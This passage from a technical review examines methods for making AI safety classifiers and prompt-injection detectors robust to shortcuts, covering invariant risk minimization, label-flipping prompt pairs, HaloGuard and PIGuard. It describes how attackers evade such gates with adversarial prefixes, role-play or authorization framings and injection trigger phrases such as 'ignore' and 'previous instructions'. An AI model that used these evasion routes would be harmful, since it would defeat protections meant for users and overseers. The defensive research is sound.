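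IRM needs the shortcut's strength to differ between environments. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the environments identical, IRM behaved like ERM because there were no differences to learn from. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start helping, and larger differences tended to help more. IRM also fails if the confounder's effect on the label changes between environments, because the relationship it needs to learn is then unstable.

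Two further experiments used more realistic shortcuts. In one, a model predicted a person's profession from a short biography. The person's gender was the majority gender for their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6% for physicians and nurses, but only from 8.4% to 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar. That is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

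The other experiment used the actors' names that *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* planted in film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows accuracy on reviews with no planted name, the matching name or the misleading one.

| Training | No planted name | Matching name | Misleading name |
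|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

A misleading name now lowers accuracy by about 5 points on average instead of 19, but the effect differs between the two kinds of review. Putting Morgan Freeman's name into negative reviews still lowered IRM's accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler's into positive ones raised it by 5.1. This means IRM had not removed the shortcut for negative reviews and had reversed it for positive ones. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the language model already had different associations with the two actors, so a single λ could not correct for both.

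Fomin's probes are also linear layers on a fixed language model, so these results are more relevant to probes than to gates made by fine-tuning a whole model. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that larger models may have enough capacity to satisfy the penalty without generalizing any better.

### Choosing which words the classifier sees

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied the idea of invariance to words. Their system has three parts. A generator selects some of a tweet's words and hides the rest. One classifier predicts toxicity from the selected words alone, and another makes the same prediction but also knows the environment. If knowing the environment lowers the loss, then the selected words mean different things in different environments, and training penalizes the generator for choosing them. The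 penalty is

λ · max(0, Lᵢ − Lₑ),

where Lᵢ is the loss without the environment and Lₑ the loss with it.

About 86,000 tweets were divided into environments in two ways. The lexical version grouped tweets by the kinds of sensitive words they contained, such as neutral names for minority groups or swear words. The dialect version grouped them by predicted dialect, including African American English. The table shows false positive rates for two kinds of harmless tweet, along with F1 on all tweets.

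| Method | Neutral mention of a minority group | African American English | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.4% | 16.9% | 91.7 |
| Deleting the listed words | 18.3% | 18.7% | 90.9 |
| Lexical environments | 3.4% | 19.6% | 91.0 |
| Dialect environments | 3.4% | 14.0% | 91.0 |

The lexical environments cut false alarms about minority groups but raised them for African American English. So how a developer divides the data determines which shortcuts the method can remove, and removing one may make the gate rely more on another.

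On tweets with neutral mentions of minority groups, false alarms fell, but F1 also fell from 90.1 to about 86, which means the classifier missed more of the toxic tweets. In one example, the generator hid the word "scumbag" and the classifier let the tweet through. Chuang and colleagues also picked the version of their model with the lowest false positive rate among those with a good enough F1. They describe no such selection for ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from this choice.

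Invariance cannot correct a mistake that annotators make in every environment. If they mark harmless tweets in a dialect as toxic everywhere, the dialect predicts the label equally well everywhere, so it passes the invariance test. This may partly explain why *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that correcting the labels worked better than trying to remove bias from the model.

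### Filtering a language model's answers

Of these studies, *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* is the closest to a working gate. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on CivilComments to filter toxic text written by GPT-3. Each user prompt produces its own distribution of answers, so such a filter constantly receives text unlike its training data. Instead of IRMv1, they used three related methods. The main one, V-REx, penalizes differences in loss between environments.

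In one controlled test, each comment began with a special token that matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 99% in the other. Every classifier got worse as this relationship weakened and then reversed in the test data, but those with a stronger invariance penalty did so more slowly.

In another experiment, grammatical mistakes were added to toxic comments in the training data and to harmless ones in the test data. ERM's accuracy was 6%. The strongest penalty raised it to 16%, which is a clear improvement but still far too low for a usable filter.

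For the real GPT-3 text, nobody knew what the shortcuts were. Zheng and colleagues tried environments based on the date of a comment and on how many identity groups it mentioned. They also proposed a way to build environments without naming a shortcut. The developer

1. destroys the real evidence in each text, for example by scrambling its words or keeping only its metadata,
2. trains a classifier to predict the label from what remains, and
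3. groups texts by that classifier's predictions, so that the strength of the misleading evidence differs between groups.

When Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using only training data, no combination of method and environments was significantly better than ERM on human labels. When they chose it using samples of the GPT-3 text, V-REx with metadata environments lowered the loss from 1.02 to 0.69 on one of the two test sets, but no improvement was significant on the other.

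### Group DRO and the WILDS benchmark

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also uses subsets of the data but has a different goal. It minimizes the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g is the average loss in group g. In the worked example, one group could be the prompts on which the shortcut is right and the other those on which it is wrong. A gate that follows the shortcut has error rates of 0% and 100% in these groups, and one that follows the content has 25% in both. Since 25% is the lower worst case, group DRO prefers the content gate. To form these groups, the developer must know the shortcut and mark it in every training example. IRM needs only the environment of each example.

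*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in real data, includes CivilComments and compares ordinary training (ERM) with IRM, group DRO and other methods. It deliberately includes datasets on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy, which left room for other methods to do better. According to Grunenwald and colleagues' summary of the results, IRM still had no consistent advantage over ERM.

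Later studies help explain this. In 2021, Dranker and colleagues found that IRM helped little on natural language inference when the environments were natural genres of text. It did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Peyrard and colleagues reported a similar contrast for language models in 2022, and the 2026 experiments also used environments built around a chosen shortcut. Other researchers tried to do without group labels. "Just train twice", for example, trains one model with ERM, then a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

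This pattern weakens the case for IRM. A developer who knows a shortcut well enough to vary its strength between environments can often balance the data instead, a simpler remedy that Tan and colleagues found hard to beat. IRM would be most valuable for unidentified shortcuts that happen to vary between natural sources, but so far the evidence that it works on them is weak.

### How many environments are enough?

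*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves conditions under which IRM succeeds in a simplified model. In this model, each text has invariant features, whose relationship to the label never changes, and d shortcut features, whose averages for harmful and harmless texts differ between environments. All features follow bell curves, and the data are unlimited.

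If the text is a linear combination of these features and the gate's representation is also linear, IRM recovers the best invariant gate when there are more than d environments, apart from rare coincidences. With d or fewer environments, if their averages are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM problem still uses shortcuts.

For example, suppose two shortcuts vary around their averages by the same amount. For harmful prompts, the averages are 3 and 1 in environment A, and 1 and 3 in environment B. For harmless prompts, they are the negatives of these. IRM rejects each shortcut alone because its strength changes between environments. But it accepts their sum, which averages 4 for harmful prompts and has the same best weight in both environments. If we add a third environment where both averages are 1, the sum averages 2 there, and IRM rejects it along with every other combination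 of the two shortcuts.

For a gate, d is unknown and may be large. Fomin found dozens of heavily weighted features that depended strongly on one dataset, but had only 17 datasets to hold out. Many of those features may overlap, and real text doesn't fit the linear model, so the theorem can't give the exact number of environments needed. Still, two or three are unlikely to be enough for shortcuts that nobody has chosen in advance.

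The result for nonlinear representations is more worrying. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a gate that uses only invariant features on text close to the training environments but follows the ERM solution everywhere else. When there are many shortcut features, its gradient penalty is almost zero, and it agrees with the ideal invariant gate on nearly all the training data. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves almost entirely like the ERM solution. If strong shortcuts helped the ERM solution in every training environment but reverse in the new one, the gate can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

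This proves that such a gate exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Still, the gate scores almost the same as a good gate on the IRMv1 objective, so a low penalty in training is poor evidence of how a gate will behave on text far from the training data.

### When IRMv1 misses the invariant gate

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs even with one shortcut and unlimited data. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the scores by one number would help. The original condition is stricter because it checks whether any change to the classifier would help. Some gates therefore pass IRMv1's check while still using a shortcut.

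IRMv1 finds the right answer in the worked example, but it can also do worse than ERM. Suppose the content feature is right 90% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut is right 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. With squared-error loss and a very large λ, IRMv1 then relies on the shortcut even more than ERM does. If the shortcut reverses and is right only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the truly invariant gate, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. Adding environments doesn't fix this if the shortcut is right more than 72% of the time in all of them.

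With a threshold of zero, all three gates give the same verdicts here because the content feature outweighs the shortcut in each, but their scores differ. When a prompt's content points to harm but its shortcut doesn't, the invariant gate scores it 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, while ERM scores it 0.45 and IRMv1 0.29. A developer who blocks only prompts scoring above 0.5, to limit false alarms, would let this prompt through with the ERM or IRMv1 gate.

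Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with logistic loss when the content feature was right 95% of the time and the shortcut was right 90% and 80% of the time. The results were less extreme for neural networks trained on a coloured-digit version of the squared-error example, where IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

### Choosing environments for a gate

Treating each dataset as an environment can fail because datasets for gates often have only one label. Suppose every prompt in one dataset is harmful and every prompt in another is harmless. If two prompts from different datasets have the same features, the harmful share for those features is 100% in one environment and 0% in the other, which violates the IRM condition. To satisfy it, a representation must never give the same features to prompts from both datasets, so IRM would reward the gate for recognizing the dataset.

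A milder version of this problem occurs when the proportion of harmful prompts differs between environments. If the content feature is right 75% of the time and half the prompts are harmful, 75% of the prompts it flags are harmful. If only 10% of the prompts are harmful, only 25% of the flagged prompts are. The best classifier therefore changes even though the feature is just as accurate. To avoid this, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportion equal in all their environments.

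A developer therefore needs to

1. apply one labelling policy to all the data, since IRM would discard insults as a shortcut if one source called them harmful and another didn't,
2. form environments that contain both labels in equal proportions, for instance by combining attacks and harmless messages from the same kind of application,
3. fit a separate one-feature classifier for each suspected shortcut in each environment and check that the weights differ,
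4. choose λ on an environment left out of training, and keep another one for the final test, and
5. compare the result with ERM on the same balanced data, because balancing alone may account for the improvement.

Useful divisions might be by application (coding, email or general chat), language, date or how the prompts were collected. Adragna and colleagues suggest separate forums within a large site, where opinions about the same groups differ. A random division doesn't help, because shortcuts are then about equally strong in every part. Very small environments don't help either, because they contain too few examples to show which relationships are stable.

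### Why a new prefix can lie outside every environment

IRM can stop an attack that exploits a shortcut IRM has removed. In the worked example, an attacker can rewrite every harmful prompt so it no longer follows the numbered template. The ERM gate then lets all of them through, because its verdict depends on the template. The content-only gate still catches 75% of them.

An adversarial prefix doesn't have to use that shortcut. The attacker can look for a prefix that changes the output of the content detector, which was already wrong for a quarter of the prompts. The prefix can also use a feature that predicted harmlessness equally well in every training environment. Comment length was such a feature in the 2020 experiment, and adding a prefix always changes it.

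A prefix may also contain text unlike anything in training. Neither the loss nor the penalty includes an example of how the gate should respond to such text. If the prefix moves the prompt far from all the training environments, the gate may rely on its old shortcuts again, as in the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Kamath and colleagues proved that rules found in a few environments can carry over to new ones. Their main result assumes that all the environments belong to one family described by a few numbers, and that the probability of each text and label is a very smooth (analytic) function of those numbers. Almost any two environments are then enough to identify the rules that hold throughout the family. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. An attacker who writes a new prefix has no reason to stay within such a family.

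A developer can add an environment for a known prefix by putting it before both harmful and harmless prompts. The invariance penalty reduced the effect of one such simple prefix, the token that Zheng and colleagues put before each comment. But that token appeared in the training data, and its relationship to the label differed between the two environments. An attacker can choose a prefix that never appeared in any training environment.

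## Training on pairs that share wording but differ in intent

Back-door adjustment and IRM use only the texts a developer already has. If every training prompt about arson is harmful, neither method has harmless arson prompts for comparison, so the developer has to write some. A label-flipping pair is two texts that share topic and wording but differ in the decisive feature, so that one is harmful and the other harmless. Researchers call a training set with such pairs added "counterfactually augmented".

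### How pairs neutralize a word

In a hypothetical training set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the word "malware" occurs in 45 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones. A developer then writes a twin for each prompt, with the same vocabulary but the opposite label.

| Training set | With "malware" | Harmful share | Without "malware" | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 harmful, 5 harmless | 90% | 55 harmful, 95 harmless | 37% |
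| Twins for all prompts | 50 harmful, 50 harmless | 50% | 150 harmful, 150 harmless | 50% |
| Twins for harmful prompts only | 45 harmful, 50 harmless | 47% | 55 harmful, 150 harmless | 27% |

If every prompt containing "malware" is paired with one that also contains the word but has the opposite label, the word no longer predicts the label. Suppose there are 50 such pairs and a logistic regression starts by giving every prompt a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on "malware" is then 50 × (0.5 − 1) + 50 × (0.5 − 0) = 0, so training leaves that weight at zero. A request for working malware appears in only one prompt of each pair, so that feature still gets a weight.

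Developers often write only harmless twins, as in the last row. This weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, since 45% of harmful prompts and 25% of harmless ones now contain the word. Adding many more harmless prompts with the word would eventually reverse the association. When Karne added harmless prompts with indirect wording, the gate similarly learned to treat that wording as safe.

### The first experiments

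Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this method for film reviews and natural language inference in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to make positive reviews negative, and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes.

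A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 80.0% of original test reviews but only 51.0% of revised ones. Training on both versions raised its accuracy to 83.7% on the original reviews and 87.3% on the revised ones. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the verdict because the workers who revised the reviews had left these words in place, so they now appeared under both labels.

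Training on the pairs also improved accuracy on new sources. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on either the pairs or the same number of ordinary reviews, then tested them on three new sources. The pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

### HaloGuard: pairs written from a policy

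The company Astroware AI used language models to write such pairs for its safety gate, HaloGuard. It started with a written policy that divides 29 areas of harm and 17 areas of ordinary harmless use into 2,940 subcategories. For each area of harm, the policy also describes legitimate requests the gate should allow.

One subcategory of arson covers choosing and using accelerants, substances that help a fire spread. The policy lists its surface cues, the words that harmful and legitimate prompts share: "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists benign confusions, the legitimate uses that a gate is most likely to mistake for arson: analysing fire investigation reports, detecting accelerants in forensic science, lighting campfires and teaching fire science.

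A language model then writes both prompts of a pair in one call, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt. In an invented example, the harmful prompt is a request for the accelerant and pour pattern that would destroy a landlord's garage, and the harmless prompt is a question about how investigators recognize an accelerant from the pour pattern in a burned garage. The harmless prompt takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics, and must not request operational detail. Under the model's instructions, setting a harmful request in a story or in the past does not make it harmless.

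The next step adds adversarial framings, such as role-play, a claim of authorization or an educational pretext. The developers allow more than 60 such patterns, along with mechanical changes like encoding the text or putting it in a table. They apply the same framings to harmful and harmless prompts, because otherwise the gate could learn to treat role-play itself as harmful and block people who just want to write a story.

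Automatic checks then compare each label with the content and remove refusals that the generating model wrote instead of a prompt. They also reject or rewrite prompts that were meant to be harmless but ask for usable instructions. The developers assign each prompt, its twin, and all their variants and translations to the same split of the data. If a prompt were in the training set and its twin in the test set, the gate might score well by recognizing a familiar topic.

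The finished corpus has 1,259,451 records in 46 languages.

| Kind of prompt | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The developers drew this corpus from a pool that contains 155,769 harmless twins, but *HaloGuard 1.0* does not report how many are in the final corpus.

For an earlier version of the gate, the developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so the gate learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated a Chinese sentence about the nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the harmless prompts as well reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

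### What HaloGuard's results show

The smaller HaloGuard model (0.8 billion parameters) averages an F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best of the other open gates in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen (7 billion parameters), averages 87.0. The larger HaloGuard model (4 billion parameters) averages about 92, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that model's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

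The developers also used prompts from four of the seven benchmarks as models of style. They took these only from the training portions, so the gate was not trained on the test prompts, but it was trained on others from the same sources. In the developers' own multilingual evaluation, the smaller gate wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. It missed only 0.3% of the harmful English prompts, so its threshold was probably too low for this test.

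The developers also checked 1,420 of the gate's errors on English benchmarks against their own policy. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, but only 3% of the false alarms. Nearly all the false alarms they reviewed were therefore real mistakes under that policy.

These results don't show how much the pairs helped. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no ablation that trains the same gate without them. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its underlying model, policy, training data, framings and thresholds, any of which could explain the higher F1. A fair test would replace the harmless twins with the same number of unrelated harmless prompts and retrain the gate.

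### PIGuard: harmless sentences with trigger words

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a gate that detects prompt injection, which was renamed for the conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It also introduced NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts that contain trigger words.

To find these words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. A typical harmless use is asking whether you can "ignore" a warning in your code.

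The repair does not use this list. Instead, it looks for words that mislead the gate itself:

1. Train the gate on ordinary prompts and attacks.
2. Give the gate every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token such as "ignore" is not an attack, so any token that the gate flags is biased.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three biased tokens, and use a language model to check that they are harmless.
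4. Add these texts to the training data and train a new gate from scratch.

These texts work by making suspicious words more common in harmless text, as in the last row of the counting example. They are not label-flipping pairs, because they have no harmful counterparts.

The table shows the error rates of three versions of the gate. The second adds 435 generated attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and CSV files, that were rare in the original data.

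| Training data | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other harmless prompts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| Basic data and new attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| Basic data, new attacks and harmless texts | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Adding only attacks increased false alarms on NotInject by about 11 points. Adding the harmless texts as well cut false alarms by 23 points, and the gate also missed slightly fewer attacks. It flagged harmless prompts with trigger words about as often as those without, which suggests that the words no longer cause many false alarms. An older method of removing shortcuts reduced false alarms almost as much, to 13.3%, but the gate then missed 34.5% of attacks.

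The improvement on NotInject is probably overstated because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the new training texts from the same instructions. On difficult harmless prompts from the separate PINT benchmark, false alarms fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

The number of harmless texts also matters. With 500, the gate wrongly flagged 25.4% of NotInject and missed 19.5% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% but missed 28.9%. The gate may have learned from the extra texts to treat trigger words as a sign of safety. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy on these same test sets, which makes their final figures somewhat optimistic.

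Testing single tokens can also miss multi-word shortcuts. A gate might ignore "previous" or "instructions" alone but flag any text that contains both.

### When pairs teach the wrong difference

Training on pairs teaches the gate to ignore every feature the two prompts share, even features it needs. Suppose 70 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones ask for step-by-step instructions. The developer writes a twin for each prompt, changing only the stated purpose so that the label flips. Now 90 of the 200 harmful prompts and 90 of the 200 harmless ones ask for instructions, so this feature no longer helps the gate tell them apart, even though it is the deciding factor in many policies.

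Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proved for a simple linear model that pairs can do more harm than good when they change too few of the relevant features. They then tested this on natural language inference by training RoBERTa on pairs with one kind of edit and testing it on pairs with other kinds. Each training set had 1,400 examples.

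| Training data | Accuracy, replaced words | Accuracy, inserted words | Accuracy, changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words improved accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases worked better overall, probably because phrases can differ in many ways. When Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit into a training set of the same size, accuracy on new genres of text also rose.

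Even with all the kinds of edit combined, training on pairs helped only slightly or hurt. On new genres, BERT scored 60.2% with pairs and 59.7% with the same number of ordinary examples, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with pairs and 73.8% without. Pairs helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Larger ordinary datasets already contain many of the differences that a model can learn from a few pairs.

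Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found much the same with 8,300 examples. Adding revised examples to 1,700 originals improved accuracy on new genres, but no more than adding ordinary examples did. The set with pairs contained only about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, perhaps because pairs repeat most of their wording.

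The edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut, such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so the revised data contained even more contradictions with negation. Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contain a negation but don't contradict the other sentence. Accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on pairs.

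### Pairs for hate speech and sexism

Among older studies, the closest to a safety gate is *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* by Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022). They trained hate speech and sexism classifiers with and without pairs, then tested the classifiers on posts that mention gender or other identities and on HateCheck, a set of difficult test cases. The table shows BERT's error rates without and with pairs.

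| Task and test set | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts mentioning identities | 36% to 43% | 44% to 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% to 37% | 64% to 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% to 8% | 35% to 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% to 49% | 57% to 41% |

The pairs reduced missed harm in every test but increased false alarms in three of the four. One likely reason is that people often made a post harmless by changing the identity word. If someone turns a sexist post into a harmless one by deleting "women", the classifier can learn that "women" indicates sexism. Training on a mixture of different edits reduced this problem for hate speech on HateCheck without lowering F1.

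Three of the four results could also be partly due to the classifier labeling text "harmful" more readily, since false alarms rose while misses fell. Sen and colleagues did not compare the classifiers at equal false positive rates. On HateCheck's hate speech cases, however, both kinds of error fell, so the pairs clearly improved the classifier there. For example, it got better at recognizing praise of minorities.

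*HaloGuard 1.0* avoids the problem with identity words by keeping the surface cues in both halves of each pair. But the words that differ could become shortcuts too. If "investigators", "statute" and "history" occur mostly in the harmless halves, the gate may learn to treat them as signs of safety. Framing harmful prompts as research or authorized work should weaken this association. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report testing whether it does, which could be done with the paired edits that reveal other shortcuts.

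### Who should write the pairs?

People write better pairs than older language models, but more slowly. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for hate speech and sexism on equal amounts of data, with pairs written by people, ChatGPT or two smaller models. On new datasets, human pairs worked best for hate speech, with ChatGPT's a close second, while a mixture of human and generated pairs worked best for sexism. The classifiers trained with human pairs did worse than ordinary ones on data like their training data, but that may be acceptable for a gate that will be used on new kinds of text.

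The smaller models' pairs often failed because the edit did not change the correct label. One sentence expressed dislike of female engineering teachers, and the model Polyjuice only replaced "engineering" with "managers". The result was still sexist but was labeled harmless in the training data. Sen and colleagues deliberately did not have people check the generated labels, but they recommend adding such checks.

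Generated edits can also be too small. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes to reviews. Training on these reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new data, and in some settings worked better than training on pairs made by people. Larger edits make it harder to say what the classifier should learn from a pair, but they may keep it from learning only one narrow difference.

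New texts can carry a recognizable style from whoever wrote them. BERT could distinguish Kaushik and colleagues' original film reviews from the revised ones 77.3% of the time. This matters little if each style is equally common under both labels. But if people wrote the harmful prompts and a language model wrote the harmless ones, a gate could learn to classify text as harmless because it sounds machine-written. HaloGuard's developers reduce this risk by generating both halves of each pair together. Developers of output gates can apply the same principle by training on a wider variety of safe answers, not just refusals.

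### Tests with adversarial framings

An attacker can copy the style of the harmless half of a pair. In the arson example, the attacker might write "I am writing a fire investigation report" before asking for help burning down a garage. Training on the pair teaches the gate that a real question about fire investigation is harmless. The gate also needs training on harmful requests that follow the same sentence, or training that requires the same verdict when only the wording changes.

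HaloGuard's training includes such examples, and the gate does well on benchmarks with adversarial prompts. The smaller version has an F1 of 98.7 on HarmBench and 95.9 on WildGuardTest. But the prompts in these benchmarks are fixed, so nobody adapted them to HaloGuard.

The developers also describe a weekly contest that comes closer to a real attack. For four days, anyone can submit prompts, which succeed if they pass the gate and then make an AI agent misbehave. A language model judges harmful answers, and a program compares any stolen secrets with the real ones, so a made-up password does not count. The developers then spend three days training the gate on the successful attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no results from this contest, so we don't know how long the gate withstands persistent attackers.

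Li and Liu also tested their gate, PIGuard, on fixed attacks. It caught 86.4% of the injections in PINT but only 68.3% of the hidden instructions in BIPIA. Later tests were harder. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes an automated search for injections hidden in an agent's data. With PIGuard in place, the search still exposed about 19% of the malicious instructions.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested PIGuard on new prompt injections without retraining it. PIGuard caught 24% of the injections meant to take effect immediately and 47% of those that wait for a trigger. After fine-tuning on similar injections, it caught about 94% of both types. PIGuard could therefore learn to detect these attacks, but its earlier training on harmless texts, which had reduced its false alarms, had not taught it to do so.

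## Requiring the same verdict when only the wording changes

Label-flipping pairs teach a gate which changes to a text should change its verdict. Developers can also train the gate on label-preserving edits, which alter the wording or framing but not the correct label, and penalize it when its score changes.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

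f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is again the text with Z set to z. If Z is whether a prompt follows a numbered template, an invariant gate gives each prompt the same score with and without the template.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case from comment moderation, in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. One of the paper's remedies, penalizing any difference between a classifier's scores for two such sentences, reduced the problem without harming performance.

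Some swaps, however, should change the verdict. A question about buying beer for a brother deserves a different answer if the brother is 15 instead of 25. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer. They trained their model to respond consistently only on the pairs where the difference doesn't matter.

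### Which penalty fits the data

Developers rarely have both versions of every text. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor also leaves a statistical pattern in ordinary, unpaired data, which training can enforce with a penalty. The pattern depends on how the labels arose:

- If the text causes the label, the predictor's scores have the same distribution for every value of the shortcut. A marginal penalty enforces this.
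- If the label causes the text, the scores have the same distribution for every value of the shortcut among texts with the same label. A conditional penalty enforces this.

The marginal penalty is the natural choice for a gate whose labels come from annotators reading prompts. The text exists before the annotators judge it, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) treats annotation as a case of the text causing the label. In a film review, by contrast, the label causes the text, because the critic's opinion exists before the review and shapes its wording.

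An invented example shows why the choice matters. Two teams of annotators each label the same mix of prompts, half severe and half mild, but only the stricter team's prompts follow a template. The strict team labels all the severe prompts and 60% of the mild ones as harmful. The lenient team labels all the severe prompts and 20% of the mild ones as harmful. Suppose a gate ignores the template and scores severe prompts 0.9 and mild ones 0.4. Its average score is 0.65 both with and without the template, so the marginal penalty is zero. Among prompts labelled harmful, its average is 0.71 with the template and 0.82 without it, because a larger share of the strict team's harmful prompts are mild. A conditional penalty would therefore penalize the gate even though it ignores the template.

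The opposite mistake can happen when a language model writes the prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones follow the template. A gate that scores every harmful prompt 0.9 and every harmless one 0.1 ignores the template, but its scores average 0.74 on prompts with the template and 0.26 on prompts without it. The marginal penalty would be positive even though the gate is invariant, while the conditional penalty would be zero.

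The marginal penalty can be wrong even with annotated data, because it assumes that the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the text. If the template comes from an attack collection, prompts that use it contain more harmful requests, and a good gate should give them higher scores on average. The marginal penalty can also be wrong if the data were selected based on both the shortcut and the label. In that case, the conditional penalty can be the right one even though the text causes the label.

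Many gates learn from a mixture of annotated and generated prompts. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends recording a dataset's causal direction when collecting it, so that later users can treat the parts differently. Neither penalty guarantees invariance, because a gate's scores can have the same distribution in both groups while individual texts' scores still change with the shortcut. Comparing two versions of the same text is more direct.

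### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, use a language model to write the other versions. They worked with six output gates, a larger and a smaller one from each of three families: Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Their scores measure safety, so a text with a score near 1 is safe and one below 0.5 is unsafe. Their procedure is to

1. have the language model Qwen 1.5 respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated hate speech dataset, and then rephrase each response,
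2. have the same model reject rewrites that change the meaning,
3. score all n remaining versions with the gate and combine the scores p₁ to pₙ into a single target p̂, and
4. fine-tune the gate to minimize (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The method takes its target from the gate's own scores, so it needs no labels, but it can also train a gate to be consistently wrong. Before training, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. After training, it scored them 0.12 and 0.44. Both verdicts are now "unsafe", which looks like a false alarm for the paraphrase.

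Those sentences don't mean quite the same thing either, since only one allows authorized people to enter. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters rated only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent as very similar. Accepting only Qwen's most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but kept just 6.5% of the true paraphrases. If a rewrite of a harmful answer removes the harm, training the gate to give both versions the same verdict teaches it to ignore a difference that matters.

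### How the average makes a gate lenient

The choice of target affects what the gate learns. Suppose a gate assigns safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95 to five versions of one answer.

| Rule | Target | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.52 | Safe |
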